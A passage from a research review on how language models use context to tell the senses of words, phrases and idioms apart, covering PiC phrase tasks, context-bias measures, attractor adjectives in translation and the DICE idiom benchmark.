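Pham and colleagues argue that retrieval training taught the models the common meaning of each phrase, regardless of its context. The PSD scores fit that explanation, but they also fit others, because a model may choose badly between two occurrences for reasons unrelated to meaning. Examining how the training changed the models' embeddings is a more direct and better test.

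### What retrieval training did to the embeddings

For this test, the researchers removed the layer that marks answers from six of the trained models and used the rest of each model to compute embeddings. They compared the embedding of the paraphrase with that of every sequence of two or three words in the passage, several hundred in all. If the correct phrase was longer than three words, they added it to the candidates. The score is the percentage of passages in which the correct phrase was the most similar to the paraphrase.

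They did this with both context-free and contextual embeddings, and repeated it with the original models, before retrieval training.

| Model | Phrase alone, before training | Phrase alone, after | With its sentence, before training | With its sentence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhraseBERT | 36.62 | 59.02 | 33.00 | 24.98 |
| BERT | 29.80 | 50.10 | 47.44 | 20.34 |
| BERT-Large | 23.76 | 32.70 | 42.80 | 11.40 |
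| SpanBERT | 20.88 | 15.22 | 14.40 | 8.92 |
| SentenceBERT | 22.30 | 53.14 | 25.14 | 20.12 |
| SimCSE | 28.10 | 50.96 | 32.40 | 37.70 |
| Average change | | +16.61 | | −11.95 |

Retrieval training raised the scores of context-free embeddings by 16.61 points on average and lowered those of contextual embeddings by 11.95 points. The change was clearest in BERT. Before the training, adding the surrounding sentence raised its score from 29.8% to 47.4%. Afterwards, adding the sentence lowered its score from 50.1% to 20.3%.

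This is better evidence for the common-meaning reading than the drop on PSD. Each passage has only one correct phrase, so a habit of choosing the first or second occurrence can't affect the result, and the documents aren't unusually long or made of two unrelated parts. The improvement is also where the common-meaning reading predicts it, in the context-free embeddings. The context-free embedding of "massive figure" is the same in every document, so it can move closer to its paraphrases only if the model has learned something about the phrase in general.

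The retrieval task often requires no context. After training, PhraseBERT ranked the right phrase first in 59% of passages without the surrounding text, while the complete PhraseBERT model reached 93%. Part of the gap probably comes from the candidates. The ranking test includes fragments such as "common thought of", which PhraseBERT rated almost as similar to "prevalent theory" as the correct answer, "common thought". A span-selection model learns where annotated phrases begin and end, and it reads the paraphrase and the passage together, so it can compare them word by word.

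The fall in the contextual scores is harder to interpret than the rise in the context-free ones. Retrieval training adjusts the last layer's vectors so that an added layer can pick out the start and end of an answer in an input that begins with a paraphrase. The ranking test removes the added layer and compares the vectors by similarity. The vectors may score badly on this test even if they still contain information about the context that the complete model can use. The effects of training also varied by model. SpanBERT's context-free embeddings got worse, and SimCSE's contextual ones improved by about five points.

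The general pattern held when two of the trained models ranked phrases on full Wikipedia pages. PhraseBERT scored 49.4% without context and 14.7% with it, while SimCSE scored 44.2% without context and 24.6% with it. Retrieval training therefore seems to have rewarded general knowledge about phrases, although the models may have lost less contextual information than these numbers imply.

### Other reasons for choosing the wrong occurrence

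A model that favored one position in the document would also score near 50% on PSD. The researchers could detect this by scoring the items with the answer in the first passage separately from the rest, but they report only one combined score. The three errors they print are weak evidence against a fixed preference in the larger Longformer, which chose the second passage for "storage needs" and "massive figure" but the first for "unrivalled power".

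A preference for a position would also be compatible with the common-meaning reading. If a model rates both occurrences of a phrase equally, their position could determine which one it chooses.

But the printed examples don't look like ties. The larger Longformer reported a confidence of 0.99 in all six answers. If that number is a probability shared among the possible answers, as is usual with span selection, two equally good occurrences would each get about 0.5. The model strongly favoured one occurrence, whichever paraphrase it was given. Perhaps it favoured the one closer to the phrase's default meaning, which for "massive figure" could well be a large number. If so, the context did affect how the model represented the two occurrences, but the model used the difference to pick the most typical use of the phrase rather than the one that fits the paraphrase. Three failures that the researchers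 chose as illustrations can't establish this, but they do suggest that "ignores context" may be too simple a description.

The format of PSD was also new to the models. They had trained on single passages about one subject, and the test documents were twice as long and changed subject in the middle. This didn't make the phrase harder to find, since average EM was slightly higher on PSD than on retrieval, but the models had never had to choose between two identical phrases.

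Length could also matter because six of the eight models read at most 512 tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) at a time. Documents in an early version of PSD averaged 469 words and punctuation marks. BERT splits uncommon words into several tokens, and the paraphrase takes up space too, so many documents must have been too long. The software cut these documents into sections, ran the model on each section and kept the answer with the highest score.

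If the two occurrences fell into different sections, the model processed them in separate runs. Each section then looked like an ordinary retrieval item with one good answer, and the result depended on which run gave the higher score. Retrieval training does little to make those scores comparable. A model could give "massive figure" a very high score in both sections, and a small difference unrelated to meaning would determine which occurrence it chose.

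The Longformers can read 4,096 tokens, enough to cover both passages. They were the best at choosing the right occurrence, at 62.0% and 65.2%, while no other model got above 58.7%. On retrieval, their lead was at most 1.4 points. The 512-token limit is therefore a plausible cause of some of the errors, but Longformer differs from the other models in more than the length of text it can read. The limit can't explain most of the problem, because even the smaller Longformer identified the correct sense in only about three items in ten, by the same estimate as before.

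The upper limit for human accuracy is uncertain too. Pham and colleagues put it at 95% for PSD, but that figure comes from people who did phrase retrieval, and the researchers didn't test anyone on documents with two occurrences of the phrase. Some of these documents are probably hard for people. For example, the official paraphrases of "unrivalled power" are "indomitable strength" for Perón's regime and "incomparable energy" for the parachute, and a careful reader could easily match them the other way round.

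Still, doubtful items would have to be extremely common to explain the models' scores. A reader who can match the paraphrases in a share $r$ of documents and guesses in the rest will be right in $(1+r)/2$ of cases. If a fifth of the documents were impossible to match, the reader would still score 90%. More than four fifths would have to be impossible for the reader to do as badly as the average model. That is hard to believe, because writing experts had judged the two meanings to be different and written a separate paraphrase for each.

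### Training on documents with both senses

If the models chose badly because their training had never required a choice, training on PSD should help. Pham and colleagues set aside 3,000 PSD items for testing, trained the models on 1,438 others, and used 500 more to select the best version of each model. They trained one set of models on PSD alone and another on retrieval first, then PSD.

| Training | Average EM+loc | Best model |
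|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 55.14 | Longformer, 62.47 |
| PSD only | 48.63 | Longformer-Large, 66.27 |
| Retrieval, then PSD | 64.24 | Longformer, 71.10 |

Training on PSD alone gave a lower average score than retrieval training. The researchers suggest that 1,438 examples were too few, and the individual scores support this. PhraseBERT scored only 35.4%. A model that always finds the phrase and then guesses would score about 50%, so PhraseBERT must often have failed to find the phrase. The larger Longformer scored 66.3% with the same small set, and training it on retrieval first did not improve its score.

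The combination raised the average by 9.1 points. The researchers report only EM+loc here, so the share of items in which the models worked out the sense can't be calculated exactly. For the best model, it is about 42% if the model found the phrase every time and 48% if it found the phrase as often as before the extra training. Both figures are well above the 30% it reached with retrieval training alone.

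A few hundred documents were enough to produce this improvement, so part of the original failure came from what the models had learned. They could use context more than their first PSD scores suggested. The clearest case is SpanBERT, which rose from 52.3% to 69.9%, close to the best Longformer, even though it reads only 512 tokens at a time. Its limited view of the document therefore can't explain its low first score.

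After the extra training, the average was still 31 points below the estimated human ceiling. A much larger training set might have closed more of the gap, since the models reached the level of trained experts on phrase retrieval, where they had 14 times as many examples. But a larger set might also teach a model shortcuts, such as matching a paraphrase to the subject of a passage without considering the phrase, so a higher score would need further checks.

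### Comparing two phrases in the same sentence

In PSD, a model has to find the phrase and then choose the right occurrence. The phrase similarity task involves no search, so the model only has to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing in a given sentence.

Pham and colleagues first compared the embeddings of the two phrases without training the encoders on the task. With the phrases alone, the models averaged 50.83% accuracy, about what guessing would give. When the embeddings came from the full sentence, the average rose to 63.43%, so the encoders' contextual embeddings already contained some information about which meaning a phrase had in its sentence.

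The researchers then trained the encoders and a classifier together on the task. With context, these models averaged 66.71%, and the best, the larger version of SpanBERT, reached 69.3%. The improvement over untrained embeddings was small, given that there were about 7,000 training items.

Without context, the trained models scored 35.40%, far below guessing. A likely reason is that the same two phrases can have opposite answers in different contexts. "Massive figure" and "huge model" mean the same thing in the sentence about the parade but different things in the one about scooters. If the first case is in the training set and the second is in the test set, a model that sees only the phrases will learn to answer "yes" and then be wrong. If there are many such pairs, memorising phrases is worse than guessing, which would confirm that the task can't be solved from the phrases alone.

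Context corrected some of the models' answers. Without a sentence for context, a classifier based on PhraseBERT judged that "permanent post" and "stable location" meant the same thing. It correctly changed its answer when given a sentence about an assistant football manager who "was not considered for the permanent post". But it may have done so only because "not considered for the stable location" is odd wording, so the gain from context could overstate how well the models distinguish senses.

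Even at face value, an accuracy of 66.71% is about what a model would get by working out the answer to a third of the items and guessing the rest. The models trained on both retrieval and PSD reach a similar level, somewhere between 28% and 37% on average. The 2022 encoders thus used context in both tasks, but they seem to have done little more than guess on most items.

### Scores from later models

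The later results for PiC concern phrase similarity. *Traffic Light or Light Traffic?* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, November 2024) reported scores for two generative models from OpenAI on the 2,000 test items. The models received written instructions and up to eight worked examples in the prompt, but no other training on the task. GPT-4-Turbo scored 73.7% without examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 62.1% without examples and 70.8% with two.

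GPT-4-Turbo scored about four points higher than the best encoder, which needed thousands of training items to reach 69.3%. That is a modest lead for a much larger and more capable model. Faulty labels probably don't account for all of the remaining errors, since three experts who checked the phrase similarity items accepted about 96% of the original versions. But the experts saw the official answers while checking, and people who answered without seeing them would probably agree with them less often.

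Asking the models to explain the phrases before answering usually made the results worse. GPT-4-Turbo's score without examples fell from 73.7% to 64.4%. In one item, a fencer "emerged champion in 3 events" on the "local circuit", and the official answer is that this phrase means the same as "community competitions". GPT-4-Turbo correctly described both as local contests, then answered "no" because a circuit suggests a more organised series of events. It had understood the intended sense but drew a finer distinction than the annotators did. If many of its mistakes are like this one, a score of 73.7% is a poorer measure of its use of context than the same score would be for an encoder that can't tell a statue from a number.

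In *Prompt based contextualized phrase embedding*, Tsakam (2025) instructed a generative model, Salesforce's SFR-Embedding-2, to define the phrase and used the last vector it computed as the phrase's embedding. On 3,500 items from the training set, comparing these embeddings gave an accuracy of 51.3% for the phrases alone and 63.3% with context. Asking for a one-word definition raised the accuracy with context to 64.8%.

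These scores are almost the same as those of the much older BERT, whose embeddings reached 51.05% without context and 64.10% with it. The items were different, so small differences mean little. But the newer generative model's embeddings clearly didn't separate the senses much better, at least when a single similarity threshold was used for every case. Tsakam suggests that the fixed threshold is part of the problem, because the right cut-off may vary between phrases.

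Neither Meng and colleagues nor Tsakam tested PSD, so the average of 55.39% applies only to encoder models from 2022. Current models would probably do much better, since GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% at choosing dictionary senses for single words. However, there appears to be no published PSD score for a model of that generation.

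## Tests that hide the word, hide the context or add misleading words

When a passage is clearly about scooter sales, a model may not need to read the phrase "massive figure" to choose "large number" as its meaning. Researchers can check for this by hiding the phrase and measuring how much the score drops. They can also hide the context to measure how well a model scores using only the phrase's default meaning. Pham and colleagues hid the context in their phrase similarity task but left the phrases visible. Liu and colleagues ran both tests on eleven datasets, and also gave people incomplete items from some of those datasets.

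### Measuring how much each part contributes

For each dataset, Liu and colleagues trained and tested BERT or a close relative on four versions of the items:

- The full version has the target word and its context.
- The context-only version has a mask in place of the target word.
- The word-only version has just the target word.
- The label-only version masks everything, so the model can learn only how common each answer is.

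Each version had a separately trained model. A model trained only on complete sentences might do badly on masked ones because they differ from its training data, even if the remaining words were enough to determine the answer.

If $M_C$, $M_W$, $M_L$ and $M_{Full}$ are the scores on the context-only, word-only, label-only and full versions, the two measures of bias are

$$\text{context bias} = \frac{M_C - M_L}{M_{Full} - M_L} \qquad\qquad \text{word bias} = \frac{M_W - M_L}{M_{Full} - M_L}$$

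A context bias of 0.9 means the context alone gives the model 90% of what it gains from the full input. The two biases can add up to more than 1 because the word and its context may both suggest the same answer.

AM2iCo, which pairs an English word in context with a word in another language, shows how this works. These are the percentages of correct answers on its English–Chinese items:

| | Context only | Word only | Full input |
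|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69 | 68.5 | 87.9 |
| BERT | 66 | 61 | 71 |

Liu and colleagues assume that people would score 50 with nothing to read. If BERT's label-only score was also 50, the context biases are

$$\text{BERT: } \frac{66-50}{71-50} \approx 0.76 \qquad\qquad \text{People: } \frac{69-50}{87.9-50} \approx 0.50$$

Subtracting the label-only score makes a large difference. Dividing 66 by 71 without subtracting it would give 0.93, which is high mostly because anyone can get half the answers right by guessing.

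BERT could use either the word or the context alone about as well as people could, but had much more trouble combining them. It was 3 points behind people when the word was missing and 7.5 points behind when the context was missing, compared with 16.9 points behind on the full input. Adding the word to the context raised people's score by 18.9 points and BERT's by 5. The human scores are rough, since two annotators judged 100 items each per version, but the difference is probably too large to be due to sampling.

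### Which tests a model can pass with half the input

The table gives BERT's biases on the development data of ten datasets, averaged over three training runs. These biases differ somewhat from those calculated on the test data.

| Dataset | What the model does | Context bias | Word bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | Compares two uses of a word | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| WiC-TSV | Compares a use with a definition | 0.89 | 0.27 |
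| MCL-WiC (English) | Compares two uses of a word | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| AM2iCo | Compares uses across two languages | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| WSD | Chooses among the word's own senses | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Sense retrieval | Searches all the senses in WordNet | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| AIDA | Links names to Wikipedia pages | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Wiki | Links mentions to Wikipedia pages | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| WikiMed | Links medical terms to Wikipedia pages | 0.45 | 1.02 |
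| COMETA | Links medical terms to a medical vocabulary | 0.03 | 1.02 |

On WiC, BERT did slightly better with the target word hidden than visible. The context also provided most of what BERT needed for word sense disambiguation and the other tests modelled on WiC, although this was less true of AM2iCo, whose adversarial items penalise models that ignore the word.

WSD and sense retrieval use the same training and test sentences, but their biases are very different. In WSD, the model receives a list of the word's possible senses, so it can compare each one with the context without knowing the word. In sense retrieval, it has to search all of WordNet, and the context alone rarely narrows the search enough. A high context bias can therefore come from a task's setup.

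The last four datasets test entity linking, which means matching a name or term in a text to its entry in a reference work. The word alone is nearly always enough to find the right entry, because few of the terms are ambiguous in the data. Liu and colleagues measured ambiguity with sense entropy, which is zero if a word always has the same sense and rises as its uses spread over several. The average was 0.210 for the sense-labelled sentences of SemCor, 0.060 for Wiki and only 0.001 for COMETA, a set of medical terms from Reddit posts.

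On the two medical datasets, the context even did some harm. One sentence says that the orchid genus "Miltonia" once included many more species, among them "Miltoniopsis". BERT linked "Miltoniopsis" to the entry for Miltonia when given the full sentence, but to the correct entry when given only the word. A model that always returns the default meaning can score very well on this kind of task, so a high score is poor evidence that the model uses context.

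People also relied more on context in WiC and more on the word in AIDA, but their imbalance was much smaller than BERT's. Some of the bias therefore comes from the tasks themselves, and BERT added to it.

### How the words in XL-WiC give away the answers

BERT's word bias on the German part of XL-WiC was 0.90, even though every XL-WiC item shows the same word twice, so the word alone should not indicate whether the two uses have the same meaning. The training data rarely contained both "same" and "different" items for one word, so BERT could learn which answer usually went with each word.

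Liu and colleagues measured this with label entropy. If $p_w$ is the share of a word's training items with the answer "same", its label entropy is

$$H(w) = -p_w \log p_w - (1-p_w)\log(1-p_w)$$

This measure is zero when all of a word's items have the same answer and highest when they are evenly split. Its average over all words that occur more than once was 0.21 for XL-WiC, 0.40 for WiC and 0.54 for AM2iCo. In XL-WiC, an average of 87% of a word's items had the same answer. If the test data had the same proportions, a model that memorised each word's usual answer would be right 87% of the time on those words without using the sentences. Native speakers who read the German sentences agreed with only 74% of the labels.

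Low label entropy does not always cause this problem. MCL-WiC's label entropy was also low, at 0.30, but BERT's word bias there was only 0.12. A memorised answer helps only if the same word reappears in the test, and perhaps few of MCL-WiC's training words do. Dataset builders can prevent the leak by using different words for training and testing or by giving each word equal numbers of "same" and "different" items.

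### What a high context-only score means

With the word hidden, BERT scored about 65% on WiC and people scored 61%. People often did worse because they thought of a different word that also fitted both sentences, such as "type" when the hidden word was "breed".

Liu and colleagues looked at 20 items in which BERT gave the official answer with the word hidden and people did not. In 11 of them, people had guessed another suitable word that justified their answer. The researchers put these words into the sentences and ran BERT again, and its answer stayed the same in 7 of the 11 cases. For example, "misdirect" has different senses in "Misdirect the letter" and in a sentence about a pedestrian who misdirected a driver. When "ignore" replaces it in both sentences, the sense is the same, but BERT still answered "different". In another pair, BERT changed its answer when "train" replaced "distance".

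The eleven items are direct evidence that some of BERT's correct answers didn't depend on the word whose meaning was in question. But because the items are few and hand-picked, they can't show how common this is.

The bias measures are less direct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words, may be better than people at using partial input, and they have no large-scale evidence of which cues it used. They also trained the context-only and full-input models separately, so similar scores don't prove that the two models reached their answers in the same way. Replacing the word is a better test because it is done on the model that normally sees the whole sentence.

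If a model can get the same WiC score without seeing the target word, the score isn't evidence that it combined the word with its context. A model that relies on context alone fails in the opposite way to one that falls back on a default meaning, but it can still score well on a test with two contrasting contexts.

### Marking a different word in the same sentence

In many newer systems, an encoder model turns each sentence into a vector separately, with markers around the target word to show which word's meaning the vector should represent. *LANE* (de Sá, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that a sentence's vector stayed nearly the same whichever word was marked, so it mostly represented the sentence as a whole.

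To fix this, they add training pairs that a model can't solve from the context. A program takes a sentence such as "Sound carries well over water", marks "carries" in one copy and "water" in the other, and labels the pair "different". The two contexts are identical, so the model can learn the right answer only from the marked words. The program adds these pairs gradually because training went worse when they were included from the start.

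The training moved the vectors for different marked words further apart, but accuracy on WiC rose only modestly, from 56.7% to 58.9% for ModernBERT, from 65.5% to 66.0% for DeBERTa-v3 and from 70.5% to 72.1% for XLM-RoBERTa. Part of this gain could be chance, and the models with the extra pairs also trained for up to twice as long.

WiC may be a poor test for detecting a larger improvement. If the context alone is nearly enough to answer the items, a model that makes more use of the word will score only slightly higher. Running the context-only and word-only baselines on the retrained models would better show whether they now combine the word and the context.

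### Made-up words and missing context

Researchers can hide a word from generative models by replacing it with a made-up one. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Yae and colleagues in which models read a sentence altered this way and had to choose among the senses of the original word. GPT-4 was right about 56% of the time, compared with about 70% on multiple-choice questions with ordinary words. Smaller models scored below 40% with the made-up words, barely above guessing.

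So GPT-4 could match a context to a definition without knowing the word, but the familiar word seems to have helped considerably. Navigli takes the drop as a sign that language models rely partly on what they already know about a word and on which senses are frequent. The figures aren't directly comparable with BERT's biases, because GPT-4 wasn't trained on sentences with invented words. It may have made some of its errors because the input was strange.

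In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026), larger models favoured the more frequent sense of "may" or "must" only when the sentences contained nothing to settle the meaning. Choosing this default is reasonable, since a reader would also have to guess. So a model that gives a phrase its default meaning in isolation may still choose another sense when the context calls for it.

### Misleading words in translation

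A model can also use the context badly, by giving too much weight to a word associated with the wrong sense. Translation makes such mistakes visible because the senses of an English word often have different translations. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (Emelin, Titov and Sennrich, 2020) gives the example "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988". Google Translate translated "spring" into German as "Quelle", a source of water. Without "hot", it correctly chose "Frühling", the season.

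They call words like "hot" attractors. To find them, they went through the English–German sentence pairs that they would use to train translation models, and identified the sense of each ambiguous noun from its German translation. They then counted how often every other English word occurred with each sense. "Summer" and "winter" often occurred with "spring" the season, and "hot" and "water" with the source of water. A sentence's bias towards a sense is the average of these counts over its words:

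$$DB(S, s) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \text{count}(w_i, s)$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$th word of sentence $S$ and $s$ is a sense. To predict mistakes, Emelin and colleagues took the bias towards the most strongly favoured wrong sense and subtracted the bias towards the right one.

They trained three types of translation model on film subtitles and three on news and similar texts. The difference in bias predicted the models' errors well. In roughly 85% of cases, a randomly chosen sentence with a mistranslated noun has a larger difference than a randomly chosen sentence with a correct translation. The best type of model, the Transformer, translated up to 96% of ambiguous nouns correctly in random sentences, but only 77% to 82% in the 3,000 sentences with the largest differences.

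But frequent senses occur in more sentences, so their attractors also have higher counts. When Emelin and colleagues selected a second set of 3,000 sentences, this time those that used the rarest senses, 64% to 73% of them were also in the first set. Many of the errors could therefore come from a preference for the default meaning, with little effect from the attractors.

Adding or replacing one adjective in a sentence separates these explanations better, because the noun and its correct sense stay the same. Emelin and colleagues started with sentences whose context appeared to make the sense clear. A program then inserted an adjective associated with another sense of the noun, or replaced an existing adjective with one. The adjective also had to appear in the training data with the noun in its correct sense, which ruled out most nonsense, such as a "flying" baseball bat. The program also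 discarded sentences that a language model scored as much less natural than the original.

An attempt counted as a success only if the model translated the noun correctly before the change and gave it the sense associated with the adjective afterwards. In one subtitle, a driver "opens the boot" to take out some flowers, and the Transformer correctly translated "boot" as "Kofferraum", the boot of a car. When the program changed the phrase to "the large boot", the model wrote "Stiefel", a boot worn on the foot. In another sentence, musicians had worked out all the "bugs" in their songs, and the model translated the word as insects after the program added "nasty".

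The added adjectives caused errors in 4.62% to 24.39% of cases, depending on the model and the type of text. Most translations survived the change, even though the researchers had chosen 10,000 examples with the strongest attractors. But these adjectives caused up to 4.25 times as many errors as a random selection, so the errors weren't just due to adding an extra word.

The adjectives didn't seem to make the meaning harder for people to identify. Two bilingual judges chose the wrong sense in 11.23% of the altered sentences and 11.45% of the unaltered ones. They rated the altered sentences slightly less natural, at 3.94 out of 5 compared with 4.18, though they often disagreed with each other on these ratings.

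An adjective that made one model choose the wrong sense usually didn't do so in another. Emelin and colleagues divided the number of altered sentences that caused this error in both models by the number that caused it in at least one. Between different types of model, the result was 10% to 18% for subtitles and 6% to 9% for news. Even for two Transformers trained on the same data from different random starting points, it was only 25% for subtitles and 12% for news. If the word counts in the training data fully determined the errors, the two Transformers should have made mostly the same ones. More likely, an attractor causes an error when a model is already close to choosing the wrong sense, and which cases are close varies between training runs.

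These were small models trained only to translate. Navigli reports that models still systematically mistranslate rarer senses in DiBiMT, a later translation benchmark. That is evidence of a preference for common senses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a misleading word.

### Misleading adjectives and newer models

*Fool Me If You Can* (Ballout and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset that applies a similar idea to choosing between two senses of a word. It has ordinary sentences, sentences with an adjective that supports the right sense, sentences with an adjective linked to the wrong sense, and natural sentences whose context contains cues for the wrong sense. *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) used the dataset to test two small generative models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, each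 with four billion parameters. The scores are F1, which balances missed answers against false ones and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | Ordinary sentence | Supporting adjective | Misleading adjective | Natural sentence with misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.907 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.790 | 0.687 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.812 | 0.811 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.847 | 0.852 |

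A misleading adjective lowered Qwen's score by about 12 points, even though the rest of the sentence still pointed to the right sense. Qwen and Gemma did much better than the older models on the natural sentences, without any training on this dataset. But the three-billion-parameter T5-XL handled the misleading adjectives better than either. So how well a model resists one kind of misleading cue doesn't reliably predict how well it will handle another.

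The training Sumanathilaka and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma may have contributed to the drop. They taught the models to write out their reasoning, starting from the nearby words closest in meaning to the target. In a sentence about putting a bat back in a bag after a match, those words include "match", "player" and "bag", which correctly suggest sports equipment. A misleading adjective is also a nearby word with a strong association, so the same method could lead the model to the wrong sense. Testing the models on these sentences before and after the training would show whether the training contributed to the drop.

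## Idioms used literally

An idiom is a fixed expression whose meaning doesn't follow directly from its words, such as "kick the bucket" for dying. The same words can also describe a foot hitting a bucket, and then a reader has to set the familiar meaning aside. That meaning can mislead a model as a misleading adjective does, but it comes from the ambiguous expression itself rather than from a word outside it.

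Idioms are a sharper test than most ambiguous phrases because many have a clear default meaning, the figurative one. The default meaning of a phrase like "massive figure" is harder to identify. *Stands to Reason* (2025) reports that in MAGPIE, a large collection of English expressions that can be idioms, 70% of the examples are idiomatic, 29% are literal and 1% are something else. A model that has learned idioms as units and ignores the context would be right about most of these examples but wrong about nearly all the literal ones.

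### How a tin bucket gives away the answer

MAGPIE contains 56,622 examples of 1,756 idioms, but *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) points out that most of its literal examples change the form of the expression. The form alone can then show that the meaning is literal, without any help from the context. In "kicked the tin bucket angrily", for example, the word "tin" is enough to show that the bucket is real. Making the bucket the subject of the sentence has the same effect.

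A model could label such examples by checking whether the wording exactly matches the stored idiom, so a word-only baseline could do well on the older datasets.

Mi and colleagues built DICE, the Dataset for Idiomatic Contrastive Evaluation, to remove this clue. They started with 783 idioms and asked GPT-4 to write three sentences for each, using the idiom literally and without changing its wording. Four annotators with university training in linguistics checked the 2,349 sentences and accepted 1,033. In one, a rule of carpentry is not to sand wood "against the grain". The researchers matched the accepted sentences with 1,033 figurative ones from existing datasets, so that each idiom had as many literal sentences as figurative ones. The finished dataset covers 402 idioms.

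The annotators rejected 465 sentences as figurative, although GPT-4 had been told to write literal ones. When asked for a literal use of "turn a blind eye", for example, it wrote about a supervisor who ignored safety hazards. The annotators rejected another 462 sentences because they thought the expression could not be literal at all, as with "set eyes on". DICE therefore leaves out some idioms whose usual meaning is so strong that even people can't find a context that overrides it.

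### Scoring single sentences and whole idioms

Mi and colleagues asked 13 models whether the expression in each sentence was figurative or literal. They set aside the results of GPT-4, which had written half of the sentences. They asked each model the question in three wordings and published the average scores.

Accuracy is the share of sentences that a model labels correctly. The other two measures apply to whole idioms. For an idiom $e$, let $C_e^{\text{fig}}$ be 1 if the model labels all of its figurative sentences correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $C_e^{\text{lit}}$ be the same for its literal sentences. With $|E|$ idioms in total,

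$$\text{lenient consistency} = \frac{1}{2|E|}\sum_{e}\left(C_e^{\text{fig}} + C_e^{\text{lit}}\right) \qquad \text{strict consistency} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e} C_e^{\text{fig}}\, C_e^{\text{lit}}$$

A model that always answers "figurative", the default meaning, scores 50% on both accuracy and lenient consistency but zero on strict consistency.

The table shows results for eight of the models, with no worked example in the prompt. The two middle columns show lenient consistency separately for figurative and literal uses. The last column is calculated from the accuracy, as the next part explains.

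| Model | Overall accuracy | All figurative sentences right | All literal sentences right | Strict consistency | Strict, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.45 | 78.52 | 80.02 | 60.36 | 53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.00 | 81.84 | 72.64 | 57.55 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 84.33 | 69.49 | 71.06 | 48.59 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.91 | 77.86 | 48.76 | 33.83 | 26 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 76.40 | 63.93 | 58.79 | 32.92 | 25 |
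| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.54 | 82.59 | 44.36 | 32.84 | 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.62 | 93.20 | 24.54 | 21.81 | 16 |
| Flan-T5-Small | 50.13 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 3 |

Mi and colleagues also print separate accuracies for the figurative and literal sentences, but those columns don't fit their definition. Flan-T5-Small, a very small model from Google, labelled every literal sentence correctly, yet its literal "accuracy" is 66.72%. That is almost exactly the F1 score of a model that always answers "literal" on a balanced test:

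$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.667$$

GPT-4o's reported accuracies also conflict. They are 87.05% and 87.30% for the two halves but 84.33% overall, and the average of two equal halves can't be lower than both. The overall accuracies and the consistency scores are safer to use.

### Does inconsistency mean that the models ignore context?

Mi and colleagues argue that a model that relied on context would do about equally well on all three measures. They take the drop from accuracy to strict consistency and the variation between prompts as signs that the models don't use context effectively.

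But a drop of this kind is unavoidable for any model that makes mistakes. DICE has 2,066 sentences for 402 idioms, or 5.14 per idiom, and a single error costs the model the whole idiom. Suppose that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in the test, made its errors at random, with the same chance of being right on every sentence. Its strict consistency would be about

$$0.8845^{5.14} \approx 0.53$$

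Its actual score was higher, at 60.36%. The same is true of every other model in the table except Flan-T5-Small, so these models' errors were somewhat concentrated in particular idioms.

Ignoring context would produce a smaller drop. If a model gives the default answer for a share $q$ of the idioms, whatever the sentence, and makes no mistakes on the others, it gets half of the sentences wrong for each idiom in that share. Its accuracy is then $1 - q/2$ and its strict consistency is $1 - q$, so an accuracy of 88.45% would go with a strict consistency of about 77%. Llama's 60% is between that and the 53% for scattered errors, but closer to 53%.

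Some of the scatter probably arose because the researchers used settings that make a model pick its answers partly at random, so it could answer the same question differently each time. That hardly affects average accuracy when a model clearly favours the right answer, but under strict scoring an occasional wrong answer loses the model credit for the whole idiom. The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-4o's strict consistency had a standard deviation of almost 10 points across three prompts with the same meaning.

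The comparison between figurative and literal sentences is better evidence that models default to the figurative reading. Llama 2 70B labelled all the figurative sentences correctly for 93.20% of idioms, but all the literal ones for only 24.54%, so it must often have answered "figurative" when the idiom was used literally. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B also favoured "figurative", though less strongly.

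Mi and colleagues describe this preference as the general trend, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B didn't show it. Both did slightly better on the literal sentences, so a fixed preference for the idiomatic meaning doesn't explain the errors they made.

A model's preference could also change with the prompt. When the researchers added a worked example with "play with fire" in both meanings, Flan-T5-XXL, which had been fairly even between the two meanings, answered "literal" almost every time. It then labelled all the figurative sentences correctly for only 1.58% of idioms. The researchers suggest that the literal use of an idiom conflicted with what the model had learned to predict. The model may also have repeated the last answer in the example, which was "literal".

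The high scores should also be read with caution because the literal and figurative sentences come from different sources. GPT-4 wrote the literal ones, which average 15.4 words, while the figurative ones come from collections of existing text and average 28.1 words. A model trained on DICE could learn to answer "literal" for any short, tidy sentence. The tested models had no such training, so they are less likely to have relied on length. But GPT-4 was asked to make the literal meaning plain, and a sentence about carpenters, sanding and wood leaves little doubt. Literal uses in ordinary writing may offer fewer clues. Taking the literal sentences from the same collections as the figurative ones would show how much this matters.

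### Common idioms and likely sentences

Mi and colleagues tested whether models do better on common idioms, as they should if they simply recall idioms from their training data. They counted each expression in enTenTen, a web corpus of 52 billion words, and compared the counts with accuracy. In nine of the 13 models, they found no consistent link. This seems to be because models tend to get better at an expression's literal uses and worse at its figurative ones as it becomes more frequent, and the two effects cancel out.

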